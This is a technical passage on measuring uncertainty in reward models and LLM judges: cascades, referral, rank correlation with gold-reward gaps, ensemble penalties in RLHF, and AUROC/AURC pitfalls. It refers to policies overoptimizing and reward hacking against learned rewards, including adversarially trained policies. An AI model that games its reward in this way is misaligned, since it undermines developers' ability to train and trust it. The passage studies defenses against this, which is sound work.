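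*Trust or Escalate* combines this procedure with a cascade. A small model, Mistral-7B, judges each pair first. If its confidence is below its threshold, GPT-3.5 judges the pair, and if GPT-3.5's confidence is also below its threshold, GPT-4 does. If GPT-4's confidence is below its threshold too, the system withholds the judgment. The researchers used about 500 held-out pairs and repeated each experiment on 1,000 random splits of the data. "Success" in the table is the share of splits in which agreement with people reached the target.

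| Method | Summaries, target 90%: coverage | Success | Chatbot Arena, target 85%: coverage | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, threshold equal to the target | 89.6% | 42.0% | 95.2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4, threshold that just meets the target on held-out pairs | 57.7% | 47.5% | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| Cascade with upper bounds | 55.7% | 90.8% | 63.2% | 91.0% |

The second method misses its target about half the time, as expected with a threshold that has no safety margin. The cascade reaches the guaranteed 90 percent and loses little or no coverage, partly because it also uses a better confidence score based on simulated annotators.

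Computing that confidence score with five simulated annotators made the cascade on Chatbot Arena cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4 once about every pair. With one annotator, the cascade cost 0.66 times as much as that baseline and still covered 60.9 percent of pairs, which was most of what it covered with five.

Annotators also disagreed more, on average, about the withheld pairs: 82 percent sided with the majority, compared with 90 percent on the other pairs.

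The guarantee assumes that new pairs come from the same distribution as the held-out ones. To test what happens when they don't, the researchers set thresholds on responses from some chatbots and applied them to responses from others. The judges still met the target in more than 90 percent of splits, with slightly lower coverage. But this shift in distribution was mild, because none of those chatbots had been trained against the judges. A threshold set before reinforcement learning has no guarantee for responses the policy writes afterwards.

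Malware detection is a harder test because attackers keep changing their software. Herzog and colleagues followed ten malware classifiers over 30 months and reset the threshold each month using scores from the previous six months. For most classifiers, withholding uncertain predictions lowered the F1 score (a measure that combines missed malware and false alarms) on the remaining predictions. This is partly because F1 falls when the system withholds correct detections.

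Even on unchanged data, the guarantee covers only the average over all kept pairs. A judge could meet a 10 percent error target overall and still be wrong on 18 percent of maths questions.

### Why calibration is neither necessary nor sufficient

If GPT-4's confidence were calibrated, setting the threshold equal to the target, as in the first row of the table, would work without held-out labels. This is one reason people often treat selection as the next step after calibration.

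Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* that calibration is neither sufficient nor necessary for good selection. The earlier model with a confidence of 0.70 on every pair has an ECE of 0 but a selective risk of 30 percent at every coverage level. A low ECE isn't necessary either, because a threshold of 0.985 removes every error in the earlier example where confidence is 0.99 when right and 0.98 when wrong.

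The same reasoning explains why recalibration often fails to improve selection. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) shows that any correction that preserves the order of the confidences keeps the same answers at each coverage level. Temperature scaling can change the order slightly when there are many possible answers, but not when there are only two. On an image task with 100 classes, it improved ECE for three different networks but barely changed their excess AURC. Ensembles of five networks reduced excess AURC the most, since averaging predictions can change the order of the confidences.

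Some calibration corrections make selection worse. Suppose a developer recalibrates the example model by merging the pairs at 0.85 and 0.95 and giving all 400 a confidence of 0.82, the share that is right. The pairs are now perfectly calibrated as a group, but a developer who wants the safest 200 must choose among 400 tied pairs, and the expected risk rises from 14 to 18 percent.

*An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026) seems to suggest the opposite. Across 25 medical conditions, a classifier gained less from withholding predictions on the conditions for which it was poorly calibrated among patients who had them. The paper concludes that calibration drives selective performance, but this correlation doesn't establish that, because a model that has learned little about a condition is likely both to be poorly calibrated and to gain little from withholding predictions.

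Calibration can improve selection when the correction uses information besides the confidence, such as the category. In an earlier example, pairs with a confidence of 0.90 were right 82 percent of the time on maths and 98 percent on casual chat. Calibrating each category separately would rank the chat pairs above the maths pairs, so keeping half of the pairs would give a risk of 2 percent instead of 10, even though the overall ECE was already 0. More generally, Rabanser and Papernot argue that the better a model is calibrated within many different subgroups, the less room there is to improve its ordering.

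Luo and colleagues also tested their argument in training. They rewarded language models for right answers and penalized them for wrong ones. Following the AURC weights, they made the rewards and penalties larger for answers ranked higher in confidence. These models had a better trade-off between risk and coverage than models trained with a Brier-score penalty, which encourages calibration.

### Referring uncertain pairs to a better judge

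Referral replaces the withheld judgments with those of a better judge:

$$\text{gain in accuracy} = \text{share referred} \times (\text{judge's accuracy} - \text{model's accuracy})$$

with both accuracies measured on the referred pairs. In the 1,000-pair example, the model is right on 110 of the 200 pairs with the lowest confidence. A judge who is right 90 percent of the time would get 180 of them, which raises overall accuracy from 70 to 77 percent. In a random fifth of the pairs, the model would already be right on 140, so accuracy would rise only to 74 percent. Random referral would have to send 35 percent of pairs to reach 77 percent.

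This calculation assumes that the judge is equally good on all pairs, but pairs that are hard for the model may be hard for the judge too. If the judge is right on only 75 percent of the least confident fifth, accuracy rises to 74 percent, and the advantage over random referral disappears. The judge's average accuracy is therefore not enough to predict the gain. Generalized risk is useful because it gives the errors that remain among pairs the judge never sees, as a share of all pairs. At 80 percent coverage, it is 21 percent. In the original calculation, the judge's mistakes add 2 percentage points, so the error rate after referral is 23 percent.

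Xu and colleagues tested referral with a reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B, which they trained on 6,766 preference pairs. The model reads both responses together and outputs a preference and an epistemic uncertainty score, which grows as a pair's features move away from the training data. It needs only one forward pass for each order of the two responses. When the uncertainty exceeds a threshold, DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, judges the pair instead. For comparison, the researchers sent the same number of randomly chosen pairs to DeepSeek-R1.

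| Benchmark | Share referred | Accuracy, most uncertain pairs referred | Accuracy, random pairs referred |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | None | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| | All | 92.3% | 92.3% |
| RM-Bench | None | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| | All | 88.1% | 88.1% |

On RM-Bench, a benchmark whose response pairs differ in subtle content and in style, referring the most uncertain 44 percent of pairs to the judge, DeepSeek-R1, raised accuracy by 13.9 points. By the formula above, the judge was about 32 points more accurate than the reward model on those pairs, compared with 20 points over the whole benchmark. Selecting pairs by uncertainty therefore did pick out ones on which the judge helped more than average.

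On RewardBench's chat questions, the reward model alone scored 95.8 percent and DeepSeek-R1 alone scored 95.5, but referring the most uncertain pairs to DeepSeek-R1 raised the score to 98.3. On safety questions, however, at the two highest referral rates, referring pairs at random scored up to 1.6 points higher than referring the most uncertain ones.

Counting referred pairs understates the time uncertainty-based referral takes, because DeepSeek-R1 took longer on the uncertain pairs. At the highest referral rate on RewardBench, evaluation took 609 seconds with uncertainty-based referral, 541 with random referral, and 1,113 when every pair was sent. A fairer comparison holds time constant. In about 540 seconds, referring 24 percent of pairs by uncertainty reached 90.6 percent accuracy, while referring 42.5 percent at random reached 89.1 percent.

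Xu and colleagues then used the same system during reinforcement learning, with four responses to each of about 20,000 prompts. On Arena-Hard, a test in which a strong model compares a policy's answers with reference answers, the policy won 28.1 percent of comparisons without referral. Referring 18 percent of pairs, selected by uncertainty, raised the win rate to 29.8 percent, while referring a similar number at random raised it to 28.5 percent.

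These differences are small relative to the apparent noise. Referring 6 percent of pairs at random lowered the win rate from 28.1 to 26.5 percent, even though it replaced some of the reward model's judgments with those of a generally better judge. The resulting policy tied for the best score on a second test, MT-Bench. The evidence that uncertainty-based referral improves judgments is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it improves the trained policy.

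## Measuring rank correlation between uncertainty and the gold-reward gap

Withholding and referral depend on whether a choice is right or wrong. When developers subtract uncertainty from a reward during reinforcement learning, the size of the error also matters, because a response overrated by 3 points needs a larger penalty than one overrated by 0.3. Some methods assume that uncertainty and error are related. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026), for example, assumes that some function of the uncertainty bounds the size of the reward's error. The rank correlation between an uncertainty score and the gold-reward gap shows whether larger errors come with higher uncertainty.

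### Spearman correlation

The usual measure is Spearman correlation. The tester ranks the responses by uncertainty, ranks them again by gap, and computes the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two lists of ranks. Without ties, this equals

$$r_s = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of responses and $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of response $i$. A value of 1 means that both lists have the same order, and −1 means that one is the reverse of the other. *Flexible Uncertainty Calibration for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials* (2025), which deals with models of the forces between atoms, calls it a standard metric for whether larger predicted uncertainties go with larger errors. As with AUROC, only the order counts.

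Even a perfect uncertainty score has a rank correlation with error size well below 1, because a standard deviation gives the typical size of an error and individual errors vary around it. Suppose half the responses have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the other half have a standard deviation of 2, and the uncertainty score reports these values exactly. The expected correlation is only 0.35. With standard deviations of 1 and 3, it is 0.51. If the score is a standard deviation, a tester can estimate this ceiling by simulating an error for each response from its reported uncertainty, then correlating the uncertainties with the sizes of the simulated errors.

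### Putting both rewards on one scale

The gap for response $y$ to prompt $x$ is

$$g(x,y) = a\,\big[r(x,y) - \bar r(x)\big] - \big[r^*(x,y) - \bar r^*(x)\big]$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score, $r^*$ is the gold reward, the bars are averages over a set of responses to the same prompt, and $a$ converts the reward model's units into those of the gold reward.

Subtracting the averages removes each prompt's constant, which does not affect preferences but would otherwise count as error.

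The averages should come from a fixed set of responses, such as several draws per prompt from the policy before reinforcement learning. Suppose a policy late in training writes four responses to a prompt, the reward model overrates them by 1, 2, 3 and 4 points, and their uncertainties are also 1, 2, 3 and 4. The correlation between uncertainty and the size of the gap is 1. If the tester computes the averages from these same four responses, the gaps become −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and the correlation between uncertainty and their size drops to 0. Subtracting these averages also removes the mean overrating of 2.5 points, which is the overoptimization that the test should detect.

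The factor $a$ matters because reward models can differ in their units. If the gold rewards are −2, 0 and 2 and the reward model gives −4, 0 and 4, the two differ only by a factor of 2. With $a = 1$, the best and worst responses would have gaps of 2 points, and any uncertainty score that is higher for extreme responses would seem to track error.

In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) scale every reward model to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This is simple, but random errors also widen the spread of a model's scores, so the scaling shrinks real quality differences too much. A tester can instead choose the $a$ that best reproduces the gold model's preference probabilities, much as in temperature scaling. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) fit the conversion on separate data and warn that turning scores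 into ranks does not make differences between two models' scores meaningful.

Differences between the members' constants can also inflate an ensemble's spread. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) reports that, across ten identically trained reward models, the median variance of the scores for the preferred response ranged from 3.81 on chat prompts to 5.14 on safety prompts. For single responses, a tester can subtract each member's average score for the prompt before computing the spread.

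### Absolute, signed and pairwise gaps

The tester then chooses between the absolute gap and the signed gap. The absolute gap, $|g|$, measures how far off the reward is in either direction. The signed gap, $g$, is positive if the reward model overrates the response and negative if it underrates it. The table shows three invented reward models, each of which assigns uncertainties of 1, 2, 3 and 4 to four responses.

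| Reward model | Signed gaps | Correlation with absolute gap | Correlation with signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrates | +1, +2, +3, +4 | 1 | 1 |
| Errs both ways | +1, −2, −3, +4 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Underrates | −1, −2, −3, −4 | 1 | −1 |

All three models get a perfect score with the absolute gap, but subtracting the uncertainty from the reward corrects every reward of the model that overrates and doubles every error of the model that underrates. Only the signed gap distinguishes these cases, which matters because selection favours overrated responses.

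If errors are equally likely in both directions, an uncertainty score that matches their size perfectly still has an expected signed correlation of zero. A signed correlation near zero therefore does not mean that the uncertainty is wrong, so it is best to also report the correlation with the absolute gap.

The third version is the error in the difference between two responses:

$$g(x,A) - g(x,B) = a\,(r_A - r_B) - (r^*_A - r^*_B)$$

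Prompt constants cancel in the pairwise error, so the tester needs no averages. The size of the error measures how badly the reward model misjudges the pair. It suits uncertainty scores for pairs, such as the spread of an ensemble's reward differences. It misses errors that affect both responses equally. For example, if the reward model overrates A and B by 3 points each, the pairwise error is zero. The sign of the error depends on which response comes first, so the tester should put the response with the higher reward first. A positive value then means the reward model exaggerates the margin.

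### Pooled and within-prompt correlation

A correlation over all responses can have the opposite sign from the correlation within each prompt. Here are two prompts with three responses each:

| Prompt | Uncertainties | Gaps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 3, 2, 1 |
| 2 | 11, 12, 13 | 13, 12, 11 |

Within each prompt, the gap falls as uncertainty rises, so the rank correlation is −1. When all six responses are ranked together, the uncertainty and gap ranks differ by 2 for four responses and match for the other two. The sum of squared differences is 16, so the pooled correlation is 1 − 96/210, or 0.54. With ten prompts that follow the same pattern, the pooled correlation would be 0.98.

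The pooled figure is high because prompt 2 has both higher uncertainties and larger gaps. Removing the prompt constants does not prevent this, since a reward model can still make larger errors, in both directions, on one prompt than on another. This could easily happen when a prompt is in an unusual language or on a specialist subject.

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) shows how much the correlation over all responses can differ from the correlation within prompts in real data, though for a judge's scores rather than its uncertainty. GPT-5 scored four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores over all responses, but only 0.27 after subtracting each prompt's average from both sets of scores.

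Differences between prompts accounted for 74 percent of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81 percent in the reference scores. These figures imply that agreement within prompts contributes only about 0.06 of the 0.47 correlation. The rest arises because both sets of scores tend to be high on the same prompts. Selecting among the four responses by GPT-5's scores achieved only 21 percent of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have brought.

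The pooled correlation is still useful for tasks such as deciding which prompts to send to human labellers, where a developer needs to know how the reward model's errors differ between prompts. For choosing among several responses to one prompt, only the within-prompt correlation matters. A test should therefore report the two correlations separately.

The tester can get the within-prompt figure by computing the correlation for each prompt and averaging the results. The correlation for a single prompt is very noisy. With four responses and no real relationship, it has a standard deviation of 0.58, and with two responses it can only be 1 or −1. Averaging over 1,000 prompts with four responses each reduces the standard error to about 0.02. The correlation is undefined for prompts on which all uncertainties or all gaps are equal, and the tester should report how many there were.

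### Gleave and Irving's test of ensembles

Gleave and Irving first found that choosing comparisons to label by low confidence or high disagreement worked no better than choosing at random. Their pool held 92,858 human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. At each step, the algorithm drew 16 comparisons at random and picked the one it estimated to be most informative. Thompson sampling, which picks a random ensemble member and takes the example that member scores highest, also brought no significant improvement across five training runs.

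Poor calibration is an unlikely explanation for this, because the predicted probabilities matched people's choices well, even on news articles, although the reward models had trained only on Reddit posts. But calibration concerns total uncertainty, and the selection rules based on disagreement rely on the epistemic part. The rules could also have been flawed, or all the comparisons might have been about equally informative. To check the epistemic part directly, Gleave and Irving used the oracle described earlier, whose known preference probabilities supplied both the training labels and the ground truth.

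All members of the ensemble started from the same pretrained language model, a small version of DeepMind's Gopher, each with a new random final layer. In the main version, each member also trained on a random half of the comparisons, with each comparison counted twice. For each test pair, Gleave and Irving measured the KL divergence between the ensemble's prediction and the oracle's. They then computed the Spearman correlation between this error and the variance of the members' probabilities.

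If the oracle gives a preference probability of 0.6 and the ensemble gives 0.77, the KL divergence is about 0.07. Like the pairwise gap, this measure is unaffected by prompt constants. But because it compares probabilities, errors at large margins barely change it. For example, if the oracle's reward difference is 6 and the ensemble's is 10, both probabilities are above 0.997. The divergence also has no sign, so it doesn't show whether the ensemble exaggerated the margin.

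Gleave and Irving found a rank correlation between uncertainty and error of 0.25 for an ensemble of 3 members and 0.36 for one of 42, the highest value in any of their experiments. Squaring 0.36 gives 0.13, so uncertainty explained at most 13 percent of the variance in the ranking of errors. Larger language models, with up to 1.3 billion parameters, did modestly better. Giving members different samples of the data also seemed to help slightly, but the difference was within the margin of error. Gleave and Irving concluded that poor estimates of epistemic uncertainty were largely responsible for the failure of active learning.

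They think this is because members fine-tuned from one language model are too similar. Fine-tuning needs few comparisons because the reward model stays close to the pretrained model, but this closeness also keeps the members from disagreeing where they are wrong. They suggest pretraining several language models and speculate that ensembles with thousands of members might be good enough.

The second suggestion looks optimistic. A variance estimated from 3 members has a relative standard error of about 100 percent, compared with about 22 percent for 42 members. An ensemble of 42 therefore already provides most of the benefit of measuring disagreement more precisely, and adding more members cannot reveal an error that all members share.

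A correlation of 0.36 is also hard to interpret, because even a perfect uncertainty score would get about the same result in the earlier example with standard deviations of 1 and 2. If epistemic uncertainty varied little among the summaries, even good estimates would have correlated weakly with error, and active learning would have had little variation to exploit. Gleave and Irving acknowledge that their results may depend on the dataset, and that summarization is a narrow task. Simulating the highest achievable correlation would have helped to distinguish poor estimates from a lack of variation.

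### Later work on disagreement and error

Afrin and Shihab's analysis shows why similar members are such a problem. Suppose each of $J$ reward models has errors with variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two models have a correlation of $c$. After removing prompt constants,

$$\text{expected disagreement} = \sigma^2\,\frac{J-1}{J}\,(1-c)$$

$$\text{error variance of the average reward} = \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,c\right)$$

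where disagreement is the variance of the members' rewards for a response. For five models with $\sigma^2 = 1$:

| Correlation between members' errors | Disagreement | Error variance of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.84 |

The models disagree four times as much in the top row, yet their average is more accurate. Disagreement and error increase together if responses differ mainly in $\sigma^2$, but disagreement falls as error rises if responses differ mainly in how much the models' mistakes overlap. The measured correlation depends on the mix of the two and could be negative.

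Later researchers have tried to make the ensemble members differ more. Eisenstein and colleagues' separately pretrained models did disagree more, but still shared some mistakes. In *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used less compute by training five small adapters on one language model, with an extra term in the training objective that pushes the adapters' weights apart.

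Zhai and colleagues then tracked uncertainty as a policy moved away from its starting point. With ordinary adapters, uncertainty rose quickly up to a KL divergence of about 50, which made it hard to distinguish good responses from those of overoptimized policies, whose KL divergence was roughly 50 to 100. With the diverse adapters, it rose more gradually over the whole range. This is evidence that the score detects unfamiliar responses, but an unfamiliar response can still have an accurate reward, and they did not correlate the score with the gold-reward gap.

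Policies trained on the diverse ensemble's average reward still overoptimized on a summarization task. Overoptimization disappeared over the range tested only when Zhai and colleagues also subtracted the ensemble's uncertainty from that reward. They ran this comparison with four random seeds.

Bukharin and colleagues found that the correlation between uncertainty and gold reward depends heavily on which responses are tested. They trained two reward models on the same gold-model labels, with the data in a different order, and used the difference between their rewards as the uncertainty score. This score had a Pearson correlation with the gold reward of −0.05 on responses from the starting policy and −0.70 on responses from a policy trained to produce high disagreement. They conclude that disagreement is useful when it is high but a poor indicator of quality when it is low, so penalizing disagreement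 may add noise to ordinary training.

These correlations use the gold reward itself rather than the gap. A response with a low gold reward has no gap if the reward model scores it accurately. But the first reward model gave similar scores to both sets of responses, so a low gold reward mostly meant that the model had overrated the response. The −0.70 is therefore roughly equivalent to a positive correlation with the signed gap.

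This result is less surprising given how they found the adversarial responses. They trained the policy to earn a high reward from the first model and a low one from the second. Where the first model's reward is roughly constant, high disagreement mostly means a low reward from the second model. The −0.70 then largely reflects agreement between the second model and the gold model on these responses. An ordinary policy trains against the reward model or the ensemble's average, so nothing steers it towards responses that one member scores low.

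No study seems to have compared a broad range of methods by this metric. *RewardUQ* covers four methods, but its test data contain preferences without gold rewards. The choice of gold reward can also change the result. Afrin and Shihab found that the rank correlation between two gold models was 0.42 on maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. Noise in the gold reward also weakens the measured correlation.

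### Zhang and colleagues' test during reinforcement learning

Zhang and colleagues measured uncertainty on the responses a policy writes while it trains against the reward model, which matter most for overoptimization. They used Anthropic HH, a dataset of conversations with an AI assistant, and TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit post summaries. For each dataset, they trained a gold model with 13 billion parameters and used it to label comparisons for a reward model with 7 billion. They drew the labels from the gold model's preference probabilities, then mislabelled 30 percent of the pairs at random. The reward models had accuracies of 69 percent on Anthropic HH and 76 percent on TL;DR.

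A policy of the same size then trained for 1,500 steps with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The researchers turned off the usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy, to make overoptimization as severe as possible. Every ten steps, they saved the policy's responses and computed the gold reward, the reward model's score and three uncertainty scores:

- the last-layer score described earlier, which is high when a response's features differ from those in the training comparisons;
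- the spread of three reward models with 7 billion parameters each;
- the spread of three reward models with 3 billion parameters each, which together are roughly as large as the single 7-billion model.

On both datasets, the last-layer score rose as the gap between the two rewards grew. The spread of the 3-billion-parameter models followed the gap less closely, and on TL;DR it did not rise steadily with the gap. An ensemble of five such models had the same problem. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the smaller models had not learned the preferences well enough. They plot these relationships but do not give a correlation coefficient.

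The plots are hard to interpret because they combine responses from the whole training run. As the policy trained, the reward model's score went up while the gold reward eventually fell, so the gap grew. The last-layer score generally rose too. Any quantity that rises during training, even the step number, would correlate with the gap. The two prompts raised the same problem, which here comes from differences between training steps. If differences between steps made up 80 percent of the variance in both uncertainty and the gap, and the step averages moved together perfectly, the pooled correlation would be 0.8 even if the two were unrelated within every step.

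The timing of the rise is some evidence that the last-layer score does not just increase with training. On TL;DR, the two rewards stayed close together between steps 100 and 500, and the last-layer score stayed low. The uncertainty from a Gaussian process, another Bayesian method, rose considerably in this period, although there was little error to detect. The last-layer score thus followed the gap better than a count of training steps would, which makes it a promising signal of when to stop training.

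The paper does not report correlations within single training steps or prompts, so it remains unclear whether the score identifies which responses in a batch are overrated. A penalty on individual responses requires a score that can do this. The saved responses might already be enough to measure the within-step correlation. If each save contains a full batch of 64, there are 150 batches, and averaging their correlations would give a standard error of about 0.01. Measuring the within-prompt correlation would require several responses to each prompt from the same stage of training.

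### Using the scores as penalties

Zhang and colleagues also trained policies with these scores as penalties, this time using reward models trained on human preferences. One policy trained on the 7-billion-parameter reward model's score minus its last-layer uncertainty. Another trained on the average reward from the three 3-billion-parameter models minus a penalty for the spread of their rewards.

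They also tested their own method, AdvPO (Adversarial Policy Optimization). Among all final-layer weights that are plausible given the comparisons, it finds those that are worst for the policy's responses on average and trains the policy against them, rather than penalizing each response separately. It measures the policy's rewards relative to those of reference responses, which here are the responses people preferred in the dataset.

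GPT-4 compared the policies' responses to each prompt twice, with the order swapped the second time. If the two results conflicted or GPT-4 rated the responses as tied, three people voted. The test used 200 prompts from Anthropic HH and 100 from TL;DR.

| Comparison | Anthropic HH: win / tie / loss (%) | TL;DR: win / tie / loss (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Last-layer penalty against plain PPO | 33.5 / 39.5 / 27.0 | 50 / 20 / 30 |
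| Last-layer penalty against ensemble penalty | 39.5 / 29.5 / 31.0 | 64 / 8 / 26 |
| AdvPO against plain PPO | 31.0 / 49.0 / 20.0 | 75 / 7 / 18 |
| AdvPO against last-layer penalty | 36.0 / 39.5 / 24.5 | 67 / 3 / 30 |
| AdvPO against ensemble penalty | 43.0 / 26.5 / 30.5 | 77 / 3 / 20 |
| AdvPO against PPO with reference responses | 35.5 / 39.5 / 25.0 | 55 / 6 / 39 |

The last-layer penalty beat plain PPO and the ensemble penalty on both datasets. On Anthropic HH, its leads of 6.5 and 8.5 points have standard errors of about 5.5 and 6, so chance could explain them. On TL;DR, its leads of 20 and 38 points have standard errors of about 9 and are much more convincing, though these standard errors do not include variation between training runs.

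The policies trained with the two penalties also used different rewards, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the uncertainty scores. The 7-billion-parameter reward model may have been better than the average of three 3-billion-parameter models. A fairer test would keep one reward and change only the uncertainty subtracted from it. Zhang and colleagues left the ensemble of 7-billion-parameter models out of this experiment and did not compare the ensemble penalty directly with plain PPO. On TL;DR, the last-layer penalty beat the ensemble penalty by more than it beat plain PPO, which suggests that the ensemble penalty may have made the policy worse.

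AdvPO's reference responses also seem to account for much of its largest gains. On TL;DR, it led plain PPO by 57 points, but by only 16 once PPO used the same references. That 16-point lead has a standard error of almost 10 points. The researchers also chose the final AdvPO policy partly by checking that its uncertainty had not kept rising, whereas they chose the PPO policy by its reward alone.

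## How the error rate and the mix of cases move each metric

The reward model in the 1,000-pair example is wrong on 30 percent of pairs. On another benchmark, or on the pairs it judges in daily use, the error rate might be 10 or 3 percent. Most of the metrics would then change, even if the uncertainty scores were as informative as before.

### The same scores at three error rates

In the simplest case, errors become rarer but the distribution of confidence stays the same within the wrong predictions and within the right ones. Thirty percent of the wrong predictions (90 of 300 in the example) and 15.7 percent of the right ones (110 of 700) still have a confidence of 0.55.

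| Metric | 30% errors | 10% errors | 3% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-detection AUROC | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Share of errors among pairs with confidence 0.55 | 45% | 17.5% | 5.6% |
| ECE | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| AURC | 0.207 | 0.062 | 0.018 |
| Normalized AURC (higher is better) | 37% | 40% | 40% |
| *RewardUQ* ranking score, α = 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.74 |

When the error rate falls to 3 percent, AUROC stays the same because it compares one wrong prediction with one right one, however many there are of each. ECE gets worse because the confidences no longer match how often the predictions are right. Pairs with a confidence of 0.55 are now right 94 percent of the time, so a model that was overconfident becomes badly underconfident.

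In the last row, every pair with a confidence above 0.55 counts as confident. The ranking score that *RewardUQ* uses more than doubles, although the flag is no better at separating correct predictions from errors. With α = 0, the score would be 0.14 at all three error rates.

The rank correlation between uncertainty and the gold-reward gap doesn't depend directly on the share of wrong choices. If the error in a reward difference has a standard deviation of 1, the model picks the wrong response in 31 percent of pairs whose true difference is 0.5 but only 2 percent of pairs whose true difference is 2, even though the reward errors are equally large in both cases. The correlation does depend on how much the uncertainty varies across the test set. In the earlier example with standard deviations of 1 and 2, a perfect uncertainty score reached a correlation of 0.35 with half the responses in each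 group. With only a tenth in the noisier group, it reaches 0.21.

### Precision of error flags

The second row of the table shows precision, the share of flagged predictions that are in fact wrong. If a flag catches a share $t$ of the wrong predictions and also marks a share $f$ of the right ones, then at an error rate $e$

$$\text{precision} = \frac{t\,e}{t\,e + f\,(1-e)}$$

In the example, $t$ is 0.30 and $f$ is 0.157. Almost half of the flagged pairs contain an error at a 30 percent error rate, but only one in 18 does at a 3 percent rate. For half of the flags to be right at a 3 percent error rate, $t$ would have to be 32 times $f$, so a flag that catches 30 percent of the errors could mark no more than 1 percent of the right predictions.

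When precision is low, referring flagged pairs to a judge can reduce accuracy. In the original example, a judge who is right 90 percent of the time raised overall accuracy from 70 to 77 percent. At a 3 percent error rate, the reward model is already right on 94 percent of the flagged pairs, so sending them to the same judge would lower overall accuracy from 97.0 to 96.3 percent.

Testers should report precision whenever flagging has a downside, such as using a reviewer's time or discarding a training pair. They should also report the error rate at which they measured it and the share of errors that the flag catches. The share matters because a flag can reach high precision by marking only a few obvious errors. AUROC is usually enough for comparing two uncertainty scores on the same predictions.

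### Why AURC needs normalizing

AURC falls from 0.207 to 0.018 in the table, but almost all of that drop comes from the lower error rate rather than from better uncertainty. Excess AURC also falls, from 0.157 to 0.018, while the normalized version barely changes.

Raw and relative AURC can move in opposite directions on real data. Jürgens and colleagues trained models to identify a molecule from its mass spectrum by ranking a list of candidates. They counted a prediction as right if the true molecule was among the top 1, 5 or 20 candidates, which gave their ensemble error rates of 87, 73 and 52 percent. Their relative AURC is 0 for a perfect ordering and 1 for a random one. When predictions were ordered by the model's confidence, it rose from 0.37 for the top candidate to 0.50 for the top 20, so confidence became a worse guide to errors. These figures imply that the raw AURC fell by half,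 from about 0.70 to 0.35.

Raw AURC is safer for comparing models of equal accuracy. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) proves that if two models have the same accuracy and one model's curve is at least as good as the other's everywhere, the models rank in the same order on the risk–coverage curve as on the ROC curve.

 When the two curves cross, the areas can still disagree, and when accuracy differs the theorem doesn't apply at all.

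### Pooling easy and hard pairs

Mixing easy and hard cases in a test set creates a separate problem that normalization doesn't fix. A test set might contain 1,000 easy pairs with a 5 percent error rate, all given the same high confidence, and 1,000 hard pairs with a 45 percent error rate, all given the same low confidence. Within each group, confidence is constant, so it can't distinguish errors from correct predictions, and the AUROC is 0.5.

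Joined together, the sets have 500 wrong and 1,500 right predictions, which makes 750,000 comparisons:

| Wrong prediction from | Right prediction from | Comparisons | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard set | Easy set | 450 × 950 = 427,500 | 427,500 |
| Hard set | Hard set | 450 × 550 = 247,500 | 123,750 (ties) |
| Easy set | Easy set | 50 × 950 = 47,500 | 23,750 (ties) |
| Easy set | Hard set | 50 × 550 = 27,500 | 0 |
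| All | | 750,000 | 575,000 |

The pooled AUROC is 575,000 / 750,000, or 0.77. Pooling also makes normalized AURC misleading, because it is 0 in each set but 64 percent in the pool.

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, writes the pooled value as a weighted average:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{between}}$$

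where λ is the share of comparisons in which both predictions come from the same group. Here λ is 0.39, and the AUROC is 0.5 within the sets and 0.94 between them.

If the groups are single prompts, λ is usually tiny. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) examines how well a language model's certainty separates its right answers from its wrong ones. One certainty score had a 0.80 chance of ranking a right answer above a wrong one when the answers were to different questions, and a 0.58 chance when they were to the same question. About 99 percent of the comparisons involved different questions, so the pooled AUROC was also 0.80.

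Bulut found a more extreme case with a probe, a small model that reads a language model's internal state and predicts whether its solution to a maths problem will be right. After only four tokens of the solution, the probe had a pooled AUROC of 0.85. When solutions were compared only with others to the same problem, on 22 problems with enough right and wrong solutions, its AUROC was 0.50. The probe had apparently learned which problems were hard. In a larger dataset of 192,000 solutions, the success rate of other attempts at the same problem gave an AUROC of 0.87 without any information about the solution itself.

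Pooling can also reverse a comparison between two uncertainty methods. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi, 2026) reanalysed 35 methods on a language model's answers to four sets of questions. In 239 pairs of methods, one method had the higher AUROC on all four sets, but in 66 of those pairs the other method had the higher pooled AUROC for some mix of the sets. In one pair, the method that led by at least 0.014 on every set trailed by 0.079 in an unfavourable mix.

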